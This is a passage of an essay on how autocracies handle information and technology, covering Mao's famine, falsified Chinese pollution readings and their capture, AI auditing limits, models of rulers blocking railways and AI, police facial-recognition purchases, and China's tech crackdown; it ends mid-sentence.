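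Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with the surplus, and he proposed sowing less. The area under grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Output fell 15 per cent that year, yet the state took more grain from the countryside and raised net exports to 4.2 million tonnes, the most in two decades. Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4 million people in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. Beijing began nationwide relief only in early 1961. Deaths that year fell to about 2 million, although villages kept less food per head than in either of the previous two years.

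No direct record shows what Mao knew about the famine, so Fan and colleagues infer it from grain transfers. Beijing decided how much grain each province sent to the rest of the country, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to their own villages. By 1959, officials in the worst-hit provinces were already selling more back, but Beijing did not shift its transfers in favour of those provinces until 1961. The provincial officials evidently knew about the famine, while Beijing either did not know or did not act.

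Historians disagree about whether Mao was indifferent to deaths in the Great Leap famine. Frank Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, writes that Mao received many reports of the starvation and demanded more grain. He quotes Mao telling a meeting in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat. The political scientist Thomas Bernstein (2013), in a review of Zhou Xun's *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, takes the remark as hyperbole, because Mao had shown real concern a few months earlier about 40,000 deaths in Yunnan.

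But in an earlier article, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), Bernstein argues that by late 1958 Mao had learned that the campaign was causing starvation, and had recognized that political pressure on officials was a major reason. Mao revived the campaign anyway after the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized it in July 1959. Peng's fall frightened other officials into silence. In Guizhou a county party secretary ordered the police to hold back 100 letters, and a propaganda official who had written to Mao about false figures and mass starvation ended up doing hard labour.

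*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* blames the famine on a planning system that could not easily collect and respond to new information. But after the floods of 1954, Beijing took almost a quarter less grain from Hubei and sent the province extra supplies, so the system could respond to bad news once it arrived. Accurate satellite pictures would have corrected the false belief that China had a grain glut. They would have done less to stop Mao from reviving the Great Leap Forward, because he already knew what harm it had done in 1958.

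### Air-quality monitors that bypass officials

The best test of a technical remedy for false reporting comes from China's air pollution readings. China promotes city leaders partly for meeting targets. Until about 2013, each city's environmental bureau collected the readings and sent them to Beijing, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the smoggiest days or write down a lower number. The government then connected the monitors to a network that sent the readings to Beijing and the public in real time. The instruments for measuring PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, stayed the same.

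Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from 654 stations in 123 Chinese cities just before and just after each city switched to automatic monitoring. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, against an average of 99.5 after the switch. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so the air had not suddenly got worse, and cities had been hiding roughly a third of their pollution. A city might have masked its earlier underreporting by switching in a season when pollution was falling, but the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched exactly on the government's deadline.

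Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities, and they found clear under-reporting in 33. Under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities, but the share of local officials convicted of corruption did not predict it. Officials lied mostly about the reading that affected their careers. PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time, while sulphur dioxide, which seldom determined it, showed no significant jump.

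Accurate figures probably helped residents too. Online searches for face masks tripled after the switch, though the government was also telling people more about pollution at the time.

### How cities influenced the monitors

Some officials then tampered with the instruments by spraying water near the sensors and, in Xi'an, stuffing cotton or gauze into the samplers (Fisman, Wang and Ye, *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, 2026). In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private companies, which it chose and paid. Cities responded by giving other work to the company that ran their monitors. That company's chance of winning a city contract in a given quarter rose by about 17 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. The increase came mainly from cities whose party secretary was still young enough for promotion.

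After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but satellite readings stayed the same. Local regulators also penalized fewer polluters within 15 kilometres of a station and more smaller polluters farther away.

Cities hid about a third of their pollution when they reported it themselves, but perhaps only a twentieth once they had to influence a private company to do it. Even this smaller distortion may have cancelled the real benefit of monitoring. Among the more polluted cities, those with contracts reduced fine-particle pollution by about 0.56 micrograms less than the others did. An earlier study estimated the total benefit of real-time monitoring at 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms.

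### What AI could check

Fisman and colleagues detected the collusion by comparing 431 contracts with station readings and satellite data. An AI auditor could do this for every city every week. It could also compare a factory's claimed sales with its electricity use, freight and tax payments, much as economists used lights at night to expose inflated GDP figures. A ruler with good satellite images in 1958 would have had trouble believing reports that overstated Shandong's grain harvest fourfold.

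Researchers have already used AI to correct false figures. Greenstone and colleagues trained a neural network to predict PM10 from satellite data and weather, using readings from after the switch. Its estimates for the earlier period were 29 per cent higher than the figures cities had reported. The method works only because the network learned from fairly reliable readings, and training it on the old ones would have reproduced the falsification.

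Fisman and colleagues faced a similar problem. The most detailed satellite estimates of Chinese air pollution use machine learning to combine satellite images with ground readings. False ground readings could carry over into the estimates, so the researchers used coarser data.

Some facts are also easier to observe than others. A satellite can show whether a steelworks is running, but not whether its managers think anyone will need the steel. Services are harder to measure than steel, as the dispute over China's productivity figures illustrates, because nobody has a good way to count the output of a hospital or a bank. Richer economies consist largely of services, so as a country caught up, satellites would help its ruler less and he would depend more on what people were willing to tell him.

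### Models trained on censored speech

The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn centralized information from the main handicap of authoritarian regimes into a decisive advantage. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace replied that AI could instead reinforce a ruler's illusions, because officials falsify the data that affect their careers, a model trained on those data repeats the errors, and few people are free to point them out.

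Suppose a model recommends loans for the provinces that report the fastest growth. Officials there inflate their figures, receive more money, build more and report even faster growth. The loans would appear well chosen, even if much of the new construction stood empty.

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, admits that the 2022 article made only plausibility claims, and cites a test by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to judge political sensitivity. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI censors became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased, because people had stopped writing the kinds of posts needed to train them. Adding more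 censored posts hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which China's censors did not control, improved accuracy significantly.

Yang tested censorship, not economic management. But if workers are afraid to post about unpaid wages, their complaints will be missing from the data whether the government wants to silence the workers or get them paid. Foreign posts would fill this gap less well than they fill gaps in political data, because people abroad may discuss Chinese politics freely but know little about wages at a factory in Gansu.

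In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data will not be enough to solve the problem. The argument is convincing for facts that leave no trace except in speech. But unpaid wages leave other traces, such as a fall in the workers' spending, which a model with access to payment records might detect.

Rulers don't hear what people leave unsaid, and propaganda can also give them false information. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, find that governments can affect large language models through the media they control. A minister who asks a model about the economy may therefore get a version of the government's own press releases.

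### False alarms and unwelcome news

An automated auditor also needs a threshold for how suspicious a report must look before it raises an alarm. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe this choice as a dilemma for governments that use AI to find opponents. These governments will punish innocent people if the threshold is low and miss real threats if it is high. Anastasopoulos and Lian think better engineering can't solve this, because threats are rare and people adapt to surveillance.

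The same arithmetic applies to false accounts. Suppose that 100 of a country's 10,000 factories falsify their figures, and that an AI catches 90 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 495 honest factories along with the 90 dishonest ones. If half of all factories falsified their figures, it would flag 4,500 dishonest factories and only 250 honest ones. Automated audits should therefore work best where lying is as common as it was among Chinese cities before 2013. As officials became more honest, a growing share of the flags would be false, and honest managers might start adjusting their figures to look normal.

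Close monitoring of one target can also lead officials to neglect everything else. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that local officials rigidly enforced China's zero-covid lockdowns for nearly three years, until protests and economic strain pushed Beijing to suddenly reverse the policy in December 2022. Even with an exact count of infections, an official who is held responsible for infections has little reason to consider the shops that lockdowns bankrupt.

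Some rulers would rather not hear the truth. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* describes a vicious circle in which repression gives a dictator more to lose if he falls. He then values loyalty over competence in his subordinates, and their incompetence makes bad decisions more likely. AI could weaken this circle, because a ruler can consult a capable model without creating a capable rival. But people still have to choose the data, adjust the model and present its results. Even if Mao had had such a model after Peng's fall, somebody would have had to show him a forecast that contradicted the official one.

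Some bosses in free countries also punish people for bringing bad news. Fan and colleagues mention Richard Fuld, the chief executive of Lehman Brothers, who fired two dissenting risk managers shortly before the bank collapsed in 2008. They also cite evidence that most Wall Street employees in the mortgage-securities business missed the housing bubble. But Fuld could not stop other investors from examining Lehman's accounts and betting against it.

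Outsiders can correct a government in this way only if they can get the facts. Starting in 2008, the American embassy in Beijing posted its own hourly pollution readings, which were typically higher than the official ones, and this helped bring about China's monitoring reform. Fisman and colleagues found the cities' contracts in a public procurement database. In 2024 the government limited public access to the most recent three years of contracts, so a researcher who started now could not repeat their study. State auditors can presumably still search the older contracts, and could use AI to do so, but they too have careers to protect.

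## Rulers who block or buy new technology: railways and facial recognition

A ruler may refuse a new technology even when they know exactly how much it would add to the country's income. In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu attributes such refusals to the risk of losing power, but he takes the size of that risk as given. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) works out which rulers face a large enough risk to refuse.

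New technology can endanger a ruler by enriching people outside the ruling group, who then use their money to compete for power, as factory owners did in the nineteenth century. It can also change where unrest is likely, which makes it harder to guard against. A ruler who knows which three provinces are rebellious can station the army there, but if new industries might cause unrest in any of thirty provinces, he has to spread the same soldiers thinly.

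Citizens could in theory use part of the extra output to compensate a ruler who lost power. But he could not force them to pay once he had lost it, so he has no reason to believe their promise.

### Which rulers block

In the model, a new technology raises output by a fraction r, and the ruler's tax income rises in proportion. Citizens replace him if they expect to gain more from a new ruler than the upheaval would cost them. That cost depends partly on chance and partly on m, the ruler's advantage over his rivals once the technology is in use. If he blocks the technology, his advantage is γ times as large, where γ is at least 1. His chance of staying in power is ½ + m if he allows the technology and ½ + γm − r if he blocks it, within the limits of 0 and 1. The r counts against him because a rival could offer citizens the output they are missing. He allows the technology if

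(1 + r) × (½ + m) ≥ ½ + γm − r

Suppose the technology raises output by 10 per cent and γ is 3. The table shows the ruler's chance of survival multiplied by output, which starts at 1.

| Ruler's advantage (m) | Survival if he allows it | Survival if he blocks it | Value of allowing | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | allows |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 | blocks |
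| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | allows |

A ruler with no advantage allows the technology because citizens would probably remove him if he refused. A ruler with a large advantage also allows it, because it doesn't threaten him. A ruler in between blocks it because he is safe only if nothing changes. With these numbers, rulers block the technology if their advantage, m, is between about 0.08 and 0.41.

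Acemoglu and Robinson then add income for the ruler that new technology does not increase, such as rents from land that serfs work. A ruler with more of this income has more to lose, so he is more likely to block new technology. He is less likely to block it if workers are well educated, because they get more out of it. He is also less likely to block it if a foreign power might invade a backward country.

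### Railways in Austria and Russia

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why some European countries industrialized late. They think the landed aristocracies of Britain and, from the 1850s, Germany were secure enough to accept industry. Elites in the United States faced too much competition to refuse it. The Habsburg and Russian monarchs were in between, since they ruled without a parliament but feared revolution. Their nobles also drew large incomes from feudal labour.

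Emperor Francis I of Austria turned down a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". His officials opposed large factories because they expected factory workers to spread revolutionary ideas. Historians cited by Acemoglu and Robinson say that the Russian government under Nicholas I feared that industry would gather discontented workers in the cities and that railways would help them move around. Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one railway line during Nicholas's reign (1825 to 1855).

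After years in the Russian archives, the historian Richard Mowbray Haywood came to a very different view, that Nicholas himself led the drive to modernize. The Worthy House's *Russia Enters the Railway Age, 1842–1855* (2025) reviews his 1998 book of the same title. Nicholas ordered a 400-mile railway from St Petersburg to Moscow in 1842, although most of his advisers had opposed it. It cost about 90 million roubles, and Haywood calls it Russia's largest construction project since Peter the Great built St Petersburg. The government also persuaded American locomotive makers to open a factory in Russia. The reviewer is Haywood's son and sympathizes with the tsar, but he quotes Haywood directly on Nicholas's leading role.

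More than one railway opened during Nicholas's reign, including a short excursion line near St Petersburg in 1837 and a line from Warsaw to the Austrian border in 1848. According to the trade magazine RailStaff, the tsar approved the Warsaw line for military reasons, and it was first used to carry troops to crush an uprising in Hungary.

Some of the opposition to railways was economic and had nothing to do with revolution. *The Beginnings of Railways in Russia* explains that the finance minister, Count Kankrin, thought the money would do more good in agriculture. He had a reasonable case, because for many years the Moscow line earned barely more than it cost to run and finance.

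Acemoglu and Robinson also write that Austria couldn't build its first railway until Francis died in 1835. But the engineer Franz Gerstner had already built one there when he visited Nicholas in 1834, according to Russian Rail. Horses pulled the wagons on that line, so the claim may still be true of steam railways.

Haywood's evidence does not rule out a narrower version of the theory. Nicholas wanted state-owned railways that could carry soldiers, but he left serfdom in place. A ruler can evidently accept a new technology and still refuse the reforms that would let other people grow rich from it. The model cannot represent this case because it treats new technology and better institutions as the same thing.

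Russia changed course more fully after losing the Crimean War in 1856. Alexander II freed the serfs, reformed the courts and built many more railways. Industry grew quickly, and so did unrest in the cities, which culminated in the revolution of 1905. Acemoglu and Robinson think this confirmed the old elite's fears. Japan's rulers also began to industrialize after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853.

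A country could also industrialize late without anyone blocking industry. Vries (2012), in *Does wealth entirely depend on inclusive institutions and pluralist politics?*, summarizes research by the economic historian Jeffrey Williamson on countries rich in land and minerals, which could earn more by selling raw materials to industrial countries than by building factories. Their landowners therefore had little reason to invest in industry. Williamson was writing about what became the Third World, but Russia also exported a lot of grain. Vries adds that the United States and Canada industrialized despite their natural wealth, and partly credits their institutions.

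Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of history "necessarily speculative". They have no separate measure of how secure each elite was, which makes it easy to classify an elite as secure because it accepted factories. A proper test would measure each elite's security before the technology arrived.

### Police purchases of facial recognition

A railway can carry rebels as well as soldiers, but facial recognition mostly helps whoever controls the cameras. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest, and whether police purchases lead companies to develop more software.

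The study took 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news events. It matched these to government contracts with 7,837 facial-recognition companies and to the official register where Chinese companies record new software.

Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, was one standard deviation higher (about 18 more events in a quarter), its police signed about 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Fast-growing cities might have both more protests and richer police forces, so Beraja and colleagues also isolated the unrest that local weather could explain. A thunderstorm, for example, can affect whether people protest on a day when there is unrest elsewhere. This method gave a larger effect, about 1.3 more contracts.

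The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually led to more unrest had about a quarter less effect where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced the effect by about 60 per cent. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies made no clear difference, so the results probably don't just reflect efficient local government. But the reduction of a quarter is only borderline significant in two of the four versions of the test. Police chose where to buy the technology, and places that bought more may have differed in other ways.

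### Whether the gains reached ordinary customers

Beraja and colleagues studied companies whose first government contract came from police in an area with recent unrest. In the two years after winning it, these companies released about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, roughly half the number an average company had produced before its first contract. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers such as shops.

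Any government contract might help a company, so Beraja and colleagues compared companies that won police contracts with companies that won contracts from other agencies in equally restive places. The companies with police contracts released about 5.5 more commercial products. Adjusting for company size and contract value reduced the difference to about 2, which was no longer statistically significant. When the researchers used weather to identify the restive places, the adjusted difference was about 1.6 and remained significant. They consider the adjustment too strict, because larger contracts are one way police demand helps a company.

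Winning a police contract also made a company 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, which is a large effect because very few of the companies exported anything. Many of the recorded exports were surveillance systems for other governments, so they show that the technology was competitive abroad, but not that it had many uses besides surveillance.

Beraja and colleagues found no sign that contracts harmed other facial-recognition companies, but they could not check whether the industry drew talent away from other kinds of AI. They also acknowledge that most of the new products were small improvements, not major inventions.

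Police contracts in areas without unrest also led to more commercial software, though perhaps not quite as much. Democracies have had similar success with security spending. Beraja and colleagues mention DARPA, the American military research agency whose work led to the internet. Facial recognition therefore shows that repression need not hold back a useful industry, but it is not evidence that a country needs repression to build one.

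The effect would probably be weaker for general-purpose AI, since language models learn little from police video. Police could still buy such models. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes how AI lets security forces search people's messages, bank records and locations much faster than they could by hand. But police contracts would have to be enormous to matter much compared with what companies such as Alibaba have promised to spend on AI computing.

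Beraja and colleagues also suggest that a ruler who keeps needing new AI may find it easier to promise not to seize the companies that make it. That would reduce the holdup problem, at least for those companies. But Beijing's decision in 2020 to halt a share sale by Ant Group, a financial company, suggests that such a promise would not be a firm guarantee.

### Would rulers allow transformative AI?

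In the basic model, rulers would not block a technology that doubled output if they had at least an even chance of staying in power after adopting it, because a 50% chance of twice the income is worth as much as a certainty of the old income. If transformative AI were that productive, blocking it might seem unlikely.

However, a ruler who risks prison or death may not accept even odds, no matter how large the prize. A ruler with income from other sources, such as oil or minerals, also has more to lose. Suppose a ruler is completely safe if he blocks AI and has a 70 per cent chance of surviving if he allows it. He would allow AI that doubled his tax income only if his other income was less than about one and a third times his original tax income.

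AI may also arrive in small steps. If each step raised output by 3 per cent and γ was still 3, a ruler would block that step at almost any m between 0.02 and 0.47. This result probably exaggerates the danger, because a small step should cause less upheaval than a large one. But a ruler who would accept the whole change at once might keep delaying the next step.

Surveillance could make rulers more willing to accept other kinds of AI. In the earlier example, a ruler who blocks new technology when m is 0.2 allows it when m is 0.5. AI surveillance could have the same effect by showing the police where new trouble was starting, which would make change less dangerous. With m still at 0.2, the ruler would stop blocking once γ fell from 3 to about 1.85.

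The same surveillance could make a weak ruler start blocking new technology. At an m of 0.05, his chance of survival is 55 per cent whether he allows the technology or blocks it, so he allows it for the extra income. If surveillance raises m to 0.2, blocking the technology guarantees his survival, so he blocks it. Better tools of control could therefore speed up growth under a firmly established dictatorship but slow it in a country where the government had only begun to escape competition.

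General-purpose AI also threatens what rulers rely on. If it did the work of clerks, a party could no longer reward its supporters with office jobs. If it helped small private companies compete with state firms, the officials who ran those firms would lose income and influence. People could ask it questions that the state media would never answer. Nicholas could own his railway and decide who travelled on it, but it is harder to control everything people do with a general-purpose model. A ruler might therefore allow AI in factories and police stations but restrict it elsewhere, giving up some of the growth it could bring.

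It is not yet clear that AI makes rulers safer overall. Joshi reports that the average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and considers AI a big factor. But the score also covers internet shutdowns and disinformation, which governments used long before they had good AI. Over the same period, young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh organized with smartphones and social media and forced their leaders from office.

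### Poorer extractive countries

Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) warns that AI could strengthen elites in poor countries without making those countries much richer. AI makes it cheaper to watch people, so a ruler has less need to win their support with clinics and roads. As von Knebel also argues, automation reduces the elite's need for educated workers. Skilled people may emigrate as political conditions worsen.

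AI also increases demand for minerals, many of which come from countries with weak institutions. The Democratic Republic of the Congo supplies most of the world's cobalt and is still among the poorest countries. After Myanmar's military coup in 2021, unregulated rare earth mining boomed and helped finance the regime. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, mineral income and a poorly educated workforce both make a ruler more likely to block new technology.

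In the model, a completely secure ruler would allow AI, whatever he earned from minerals. But adopting a technology costs nothing in the model. In practice, a poor country would have to pay for power lines, internet connections and training before AI could do much for its economy. A ruler who lives comfortably on cobalt may not object to AI but still see no reason to pay for them. Surveillance software is cheaper, and he can import it ready-made.

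AI could also help governments collect taxes and detect fraud. Rethink Priorities expects such tools to achieve little where the ruler's friends do not have to pay, because software that identifies a tax evader cannot make a court convict him. These claims are mostly forecasts so far. Congo was poor long before the AI boom, so its poverty does not show what AI does to a mineral exporter.

### Protecting incumbents in democracies

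Elected governments also want technology that gives them more control. Rethink Priorities describes how the US Department of Defense pressed the AI company Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its tools, which could include mass surveillance of Americans.

Democracies also restrict AI that competes with established professions. In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars AI from providing therapy but lets licensed therapists use it for administrative work. The law protects therapists from competition and patients from bad advice, so it is hard to tell how much each motive mattered.

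Acemoglu and Robinson would expect this resistance to be weaker than a threatened ruler's, because therapists could lose income but do not control the state. Illinois voters can also see what happens in states that allow AI therapy, and elect different legislators if it works well there. If Illinois kept the ban despite good evidence that AI therapy was safe and effective, that would suggest the ban's main purpose was to protect therapists.

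## China's crackdown on its technology companies

A ruler who welcomes a new technology can still deter investors if they expect him to take the proceeds. China's recent experience shows how much this holdup problem can matter. In late 2020 its government cracked down on the private companies that had built the country's internet industry, and within a few years it was asking them to invest in AI.

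### How English lenders came to trust the Crown

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) is the classic account of credible commitment. In the early seventeenth century, English kings often borrowed by threat. The Crown took a forced loan of £111,891 in 1604–05, supposedly for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented the sort of people who lent to the Crown. Judges also became independent of the Crown. Within nine years, government borrowing had grown more than tenfold.

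North and Weingast argue that a ruler can earn trust either by building a record of keeping promises or by accepting rules that prevent him from breaking his word. They think the first method seldom lasts, because a ruler eventually needs money, usually for a war, badly enough to break his promises.

Their reading of the English evidence has critics. In a reply also titled *Constitutions and Commitment*, Sussman and Yafeh found that the risk premium on British government debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012) defends the importance of 1688 but credits different reforms. England was also at war for most of those nine years, which gave the government more reason to borrow, but earlier kings had needed money too and could not raise it. Parliament probably made lenders more willing to lend, even if borrowing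 remained expensive.

### What fear of seizure does to an investment

The value of a project that its owner might lose is

V = R × (x + x² + … + xⁿ), where x = (1 − s) / (1 + i)

R is the yearly return, n is the number of years it lasts, i is the interest rate and s is the chance each year that the state seizes the project. The table compares two projects that each cost 100, at an interest rate of 8 per cent.

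| Project | Value with no risk | Value with a 10% yearly risk | Highest risk at which it is worth building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 30 a year for five years | 120 | 90 | about 6% a year |
| Returns 68 a year for two years | 121 | 104 | about 12% a year |

Without the risk of seizure, the short and long projects are almost equally attractive. With a 10 per cent risk, an investor would still build the short one but would lose money on average by building the long one. Fear of seizure therefore does the most damage to projects that take years to pay off, such as factories and new kinds of technology. A country might keep many shops and trading firms but lose its most ambitious companies.

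### From Ant Group to private tutoring

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticized China's financial regulators. Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, a payment and lending business, was about to sell $37 billion of shares in what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. The authorities halted the offering in early November, two days before trading was due to begin.

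The authorities then moved on to other companies. In 2021 the antitrust regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.6 billion, and began a three-year "rectification" of its business, according to KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda*. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York at the end of June 2021. Within days, regulators opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi left the New York exchange the following year. In July 2021 the government also banned for-profit tutoring of children in core school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry.

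The government had ordinary reasons for some of the crackdown. Zhang reports in *A timeline of China's 32-month Big Tech crackdown* that officials worried the platforms had become too large and powerful, a concern many democracies share. Ant did much of its lending with other banks' money, which would have worried regulators anywhere. But investors could not know which company would be next or how far the government would go.

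### What the crackdown cost

Five of the largest companies lost about $1.1 trillion in market value between the halted share sale and July 2023, according to Inquirer Business' *Beijing’s regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech* (2023). Their share prices fell by 40 to 71 per cent. Murdoch and Zhu (2023) report in *Alibaba and Tencent buoyed by hope of end to tech crackdown* that Ant then offered to buy back shares at 75 per cent below the price it had planned in 2020.

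Deccan Herald's *Jack Ma's clash with China costs Ant, Alibaba $850 billion* puts Alibaba's own loss at about $620 billion, more than 200 times its fine. Investors were evidently worried about much more than the fine, but the government was not their only concern. China's economy was slowing, Alibaba was losing customers to newer rivals, and technology shares fell in many countries in 2022. A fall in share price also doesn't measure lost output, because shareholders can lose money when a company stops overcharging its customers, who then benefit.

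Investment in new companies is a better guide to future growth, though some widely repeated figures are unreliable. In 2024 newspapers reported that the number of start-ups founded each year had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. Yicai Global's *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year* (2024) reports that the founder of IT Juzi, the research firm that supplied the data, disputed this use of the data. IT Juzi's count of investments shows a much smaller fall. Caijing's *第三季度创投市场量额齐升 单季投融资超4000亿元* (2026) reports 9,331 deals worth 1.5 trillion yuan in 2021 and 6,907 worth 0.8 trillion in 2023, a drop of 26 per cent in number and 47 per cent in value.

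Even that fall cannot be attributed to the crackdown alone, because American venture investment also fell by about half over those two years as interest rates rose. American restrictions on investment had some influence as well. S&P Global (2024) names them as one reason that funding rounds involving American venture firms in mainland China shrank by 52 per cent in 2023.

The best estimate comes from *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, which compares 168 industries within China from 2020 to 2022. The big platforms had been heavily involved in 41 of them before February 2021, when the government issued new antitrust guidelines for platforms. Afterwards, the number of investments a month in those industries fell by about 23 per cent relative to the other 127, and the number of new firms entering them fell by about 17 per cent. Interest rates and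 the pandemic affected both groups, so they are less likely to explain the difference.

Rong and colleagues found that the decline came mainly from early-stage investment. The risk of seizure should deter this kind of investment most, because investors wait longest for a return. But Alibaba and Tencent had been major investors in start-ups, and the guidelines directly restricted such investments, so not all of the decline was due to fear. Some of the money may also have gone to the 127 other industries, in which case the country as a whole lost less investment than the comparison suggests.

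Start-ups can suffer even when the government acts only against giants. Suppose a fund puts 10 into each of ten companies, nine fail, and the tenth sells for 200, doubling the fund's money. If investors expect the state to halve the value of any company that becomes very successful, the same fund would expect to get back only the 100 it spent. It would then have no reason to fund any of the ten, even though the state would interfere with only one.

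### The turn back towards private firms

In July 2023 the central bank and other regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan and said they had dealt with most of the platforms' main problems. A few days later, the state planning agency praised Alibaba and Tencent for their innovation. On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma, in Beijing and promised to support private business. A week later, Alibaba announced its three-year spending plan for cloud and AI computing.

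The Private Economy Promotion Law followed on 20 May 2025. China's Ministry of Commerce counts 26 uses of "equality", "fairness" and "equal treatment" in the law's 78 articles, on matters such as competition, finance and the protection of rights. Horsley (2025), in *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law*, points out that many of the problems the law addresses arose because officials ignored existing law. The new law includes few concrete ways to hold them to account. The Diplomat (2025) describes it as an attempt to protect the private sector as a source of wealth while keeping it under control.

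Investment has nevertheless recovered. The quarterly figures in Caijing add up to 9,442 deals in the first nine months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2021. But in the third quarter, state-backed investors took part in more than half of all deals for the first time. They still often require repurchase clauses, which can oblige a company or its founder to buy back the investor's shares. The 43 largest deals accounted for 46 per cent of the money, while 881 deals of less than 10 million yuan shared 0.4 per cent.

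AI accounts for the recovery. TMTPost's *前三季度中国股权投资市场投资超9300亿元，AI与机器人领域投资暴涨超200%* reports that total investment rose by 27.5 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, while investment in AI and robotics rose by 212 per cent to more than 400 billion yuan. This implies that investment in everything else fell by more than a tenth. If the new law had reassured investors, other industries should have benefited too, unless AI drew money away from them.

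Foreign investors have not returned in the same way. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) reports that deals involving foreigners peaked at 9 to 10 per cent of the value of Chinese AI venture deals between 2018 and 2021, but later fell to 3.7 per cent. Government-linked investors went from fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 to more than 140 in 2025. American restrictions explain part of the fall in the foreign share, so it is not a reliable measure of trust in Beijing.

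### The Manus order

The company behind Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users, began in China in 2022. It moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. In March 2026 the Chinese authorities called Manus's two founders to Beijing for meetings and then stopped them from leaving the country, as Quartz (2026) reports.

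On 27 April, China's planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). By June, Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). By September, Manus was independent again under its original founders (TechNode, 2026, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*).

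The state took neither the company nor its profits, and governments in many countries block foreign purchases on security grounds. But Meta had already completed this purchase, and Manus had already left China. Start-up investors usually hope to sell the company, so losing the right to sell to the highest bidder lowers the value of their investment much as a tax would. If the founders' $1 billion is a fair guide to what Manus was worth without Meta, the order cost the sellers about half the value of the deal.

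Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, told CNBC that founders now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China" (International Business Times UK, *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*). The order could help China by keeping talented people at home, but it could also persuade some of them to leave before they start a company. Researchers could test this by comparing where Chinese AI graduates started their first companies before and after April 2026.

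### Whether promises can work without courts

A ruler who expects to deal with investors for many years has a reason to treat them well even if no court can make him. Suppose he can seize companies worth 100 now, or leave them alone and collect 10 a year in tax, starting this year. He values next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's, and he sees a 2 per cent chance each year of losing power. The taxes are worth about 145 to him, so he leaves the companies alone. If a war or a rebellion raises the yearly chance of losing power to 20 per cent, the taxes are worth only about 42, so he seizes the companies.

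This argument explains why most autocrats usually leave most businesses alone, but it does not explain China's crackdown very well. Xi was not short of money or in obvious danger in 2020. The companies had become powerful, and Beijing was willing to give up income to control them. In the model, a ruler cares only about income, but a large private company can threaten his authority because it is doing well.

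Repeated dealing probably helped end the crackdown. Investment fell, growth slowed, and the government changed its tone. But more than four years passed between the halted share sale and Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs, which is nearly as long as the five-year project in the table lasts.

Gehlbach and Keefer (2007), in *Investment Without Democracy*, argue that a ruling party can do some of the work of courts and parliaments. In their model, a ruler can rob a few investors safely, because a small group is afraid to resist. If he robs more than a certain number, k, and they know about one another, they all resist, and he keeps only a fraction f of what he tried to take. Party members learn when the ruler robs another member, while outsiders cannot see what happens to other outsiders. If s investors belong to the party, the ruler stops at k of them as long as

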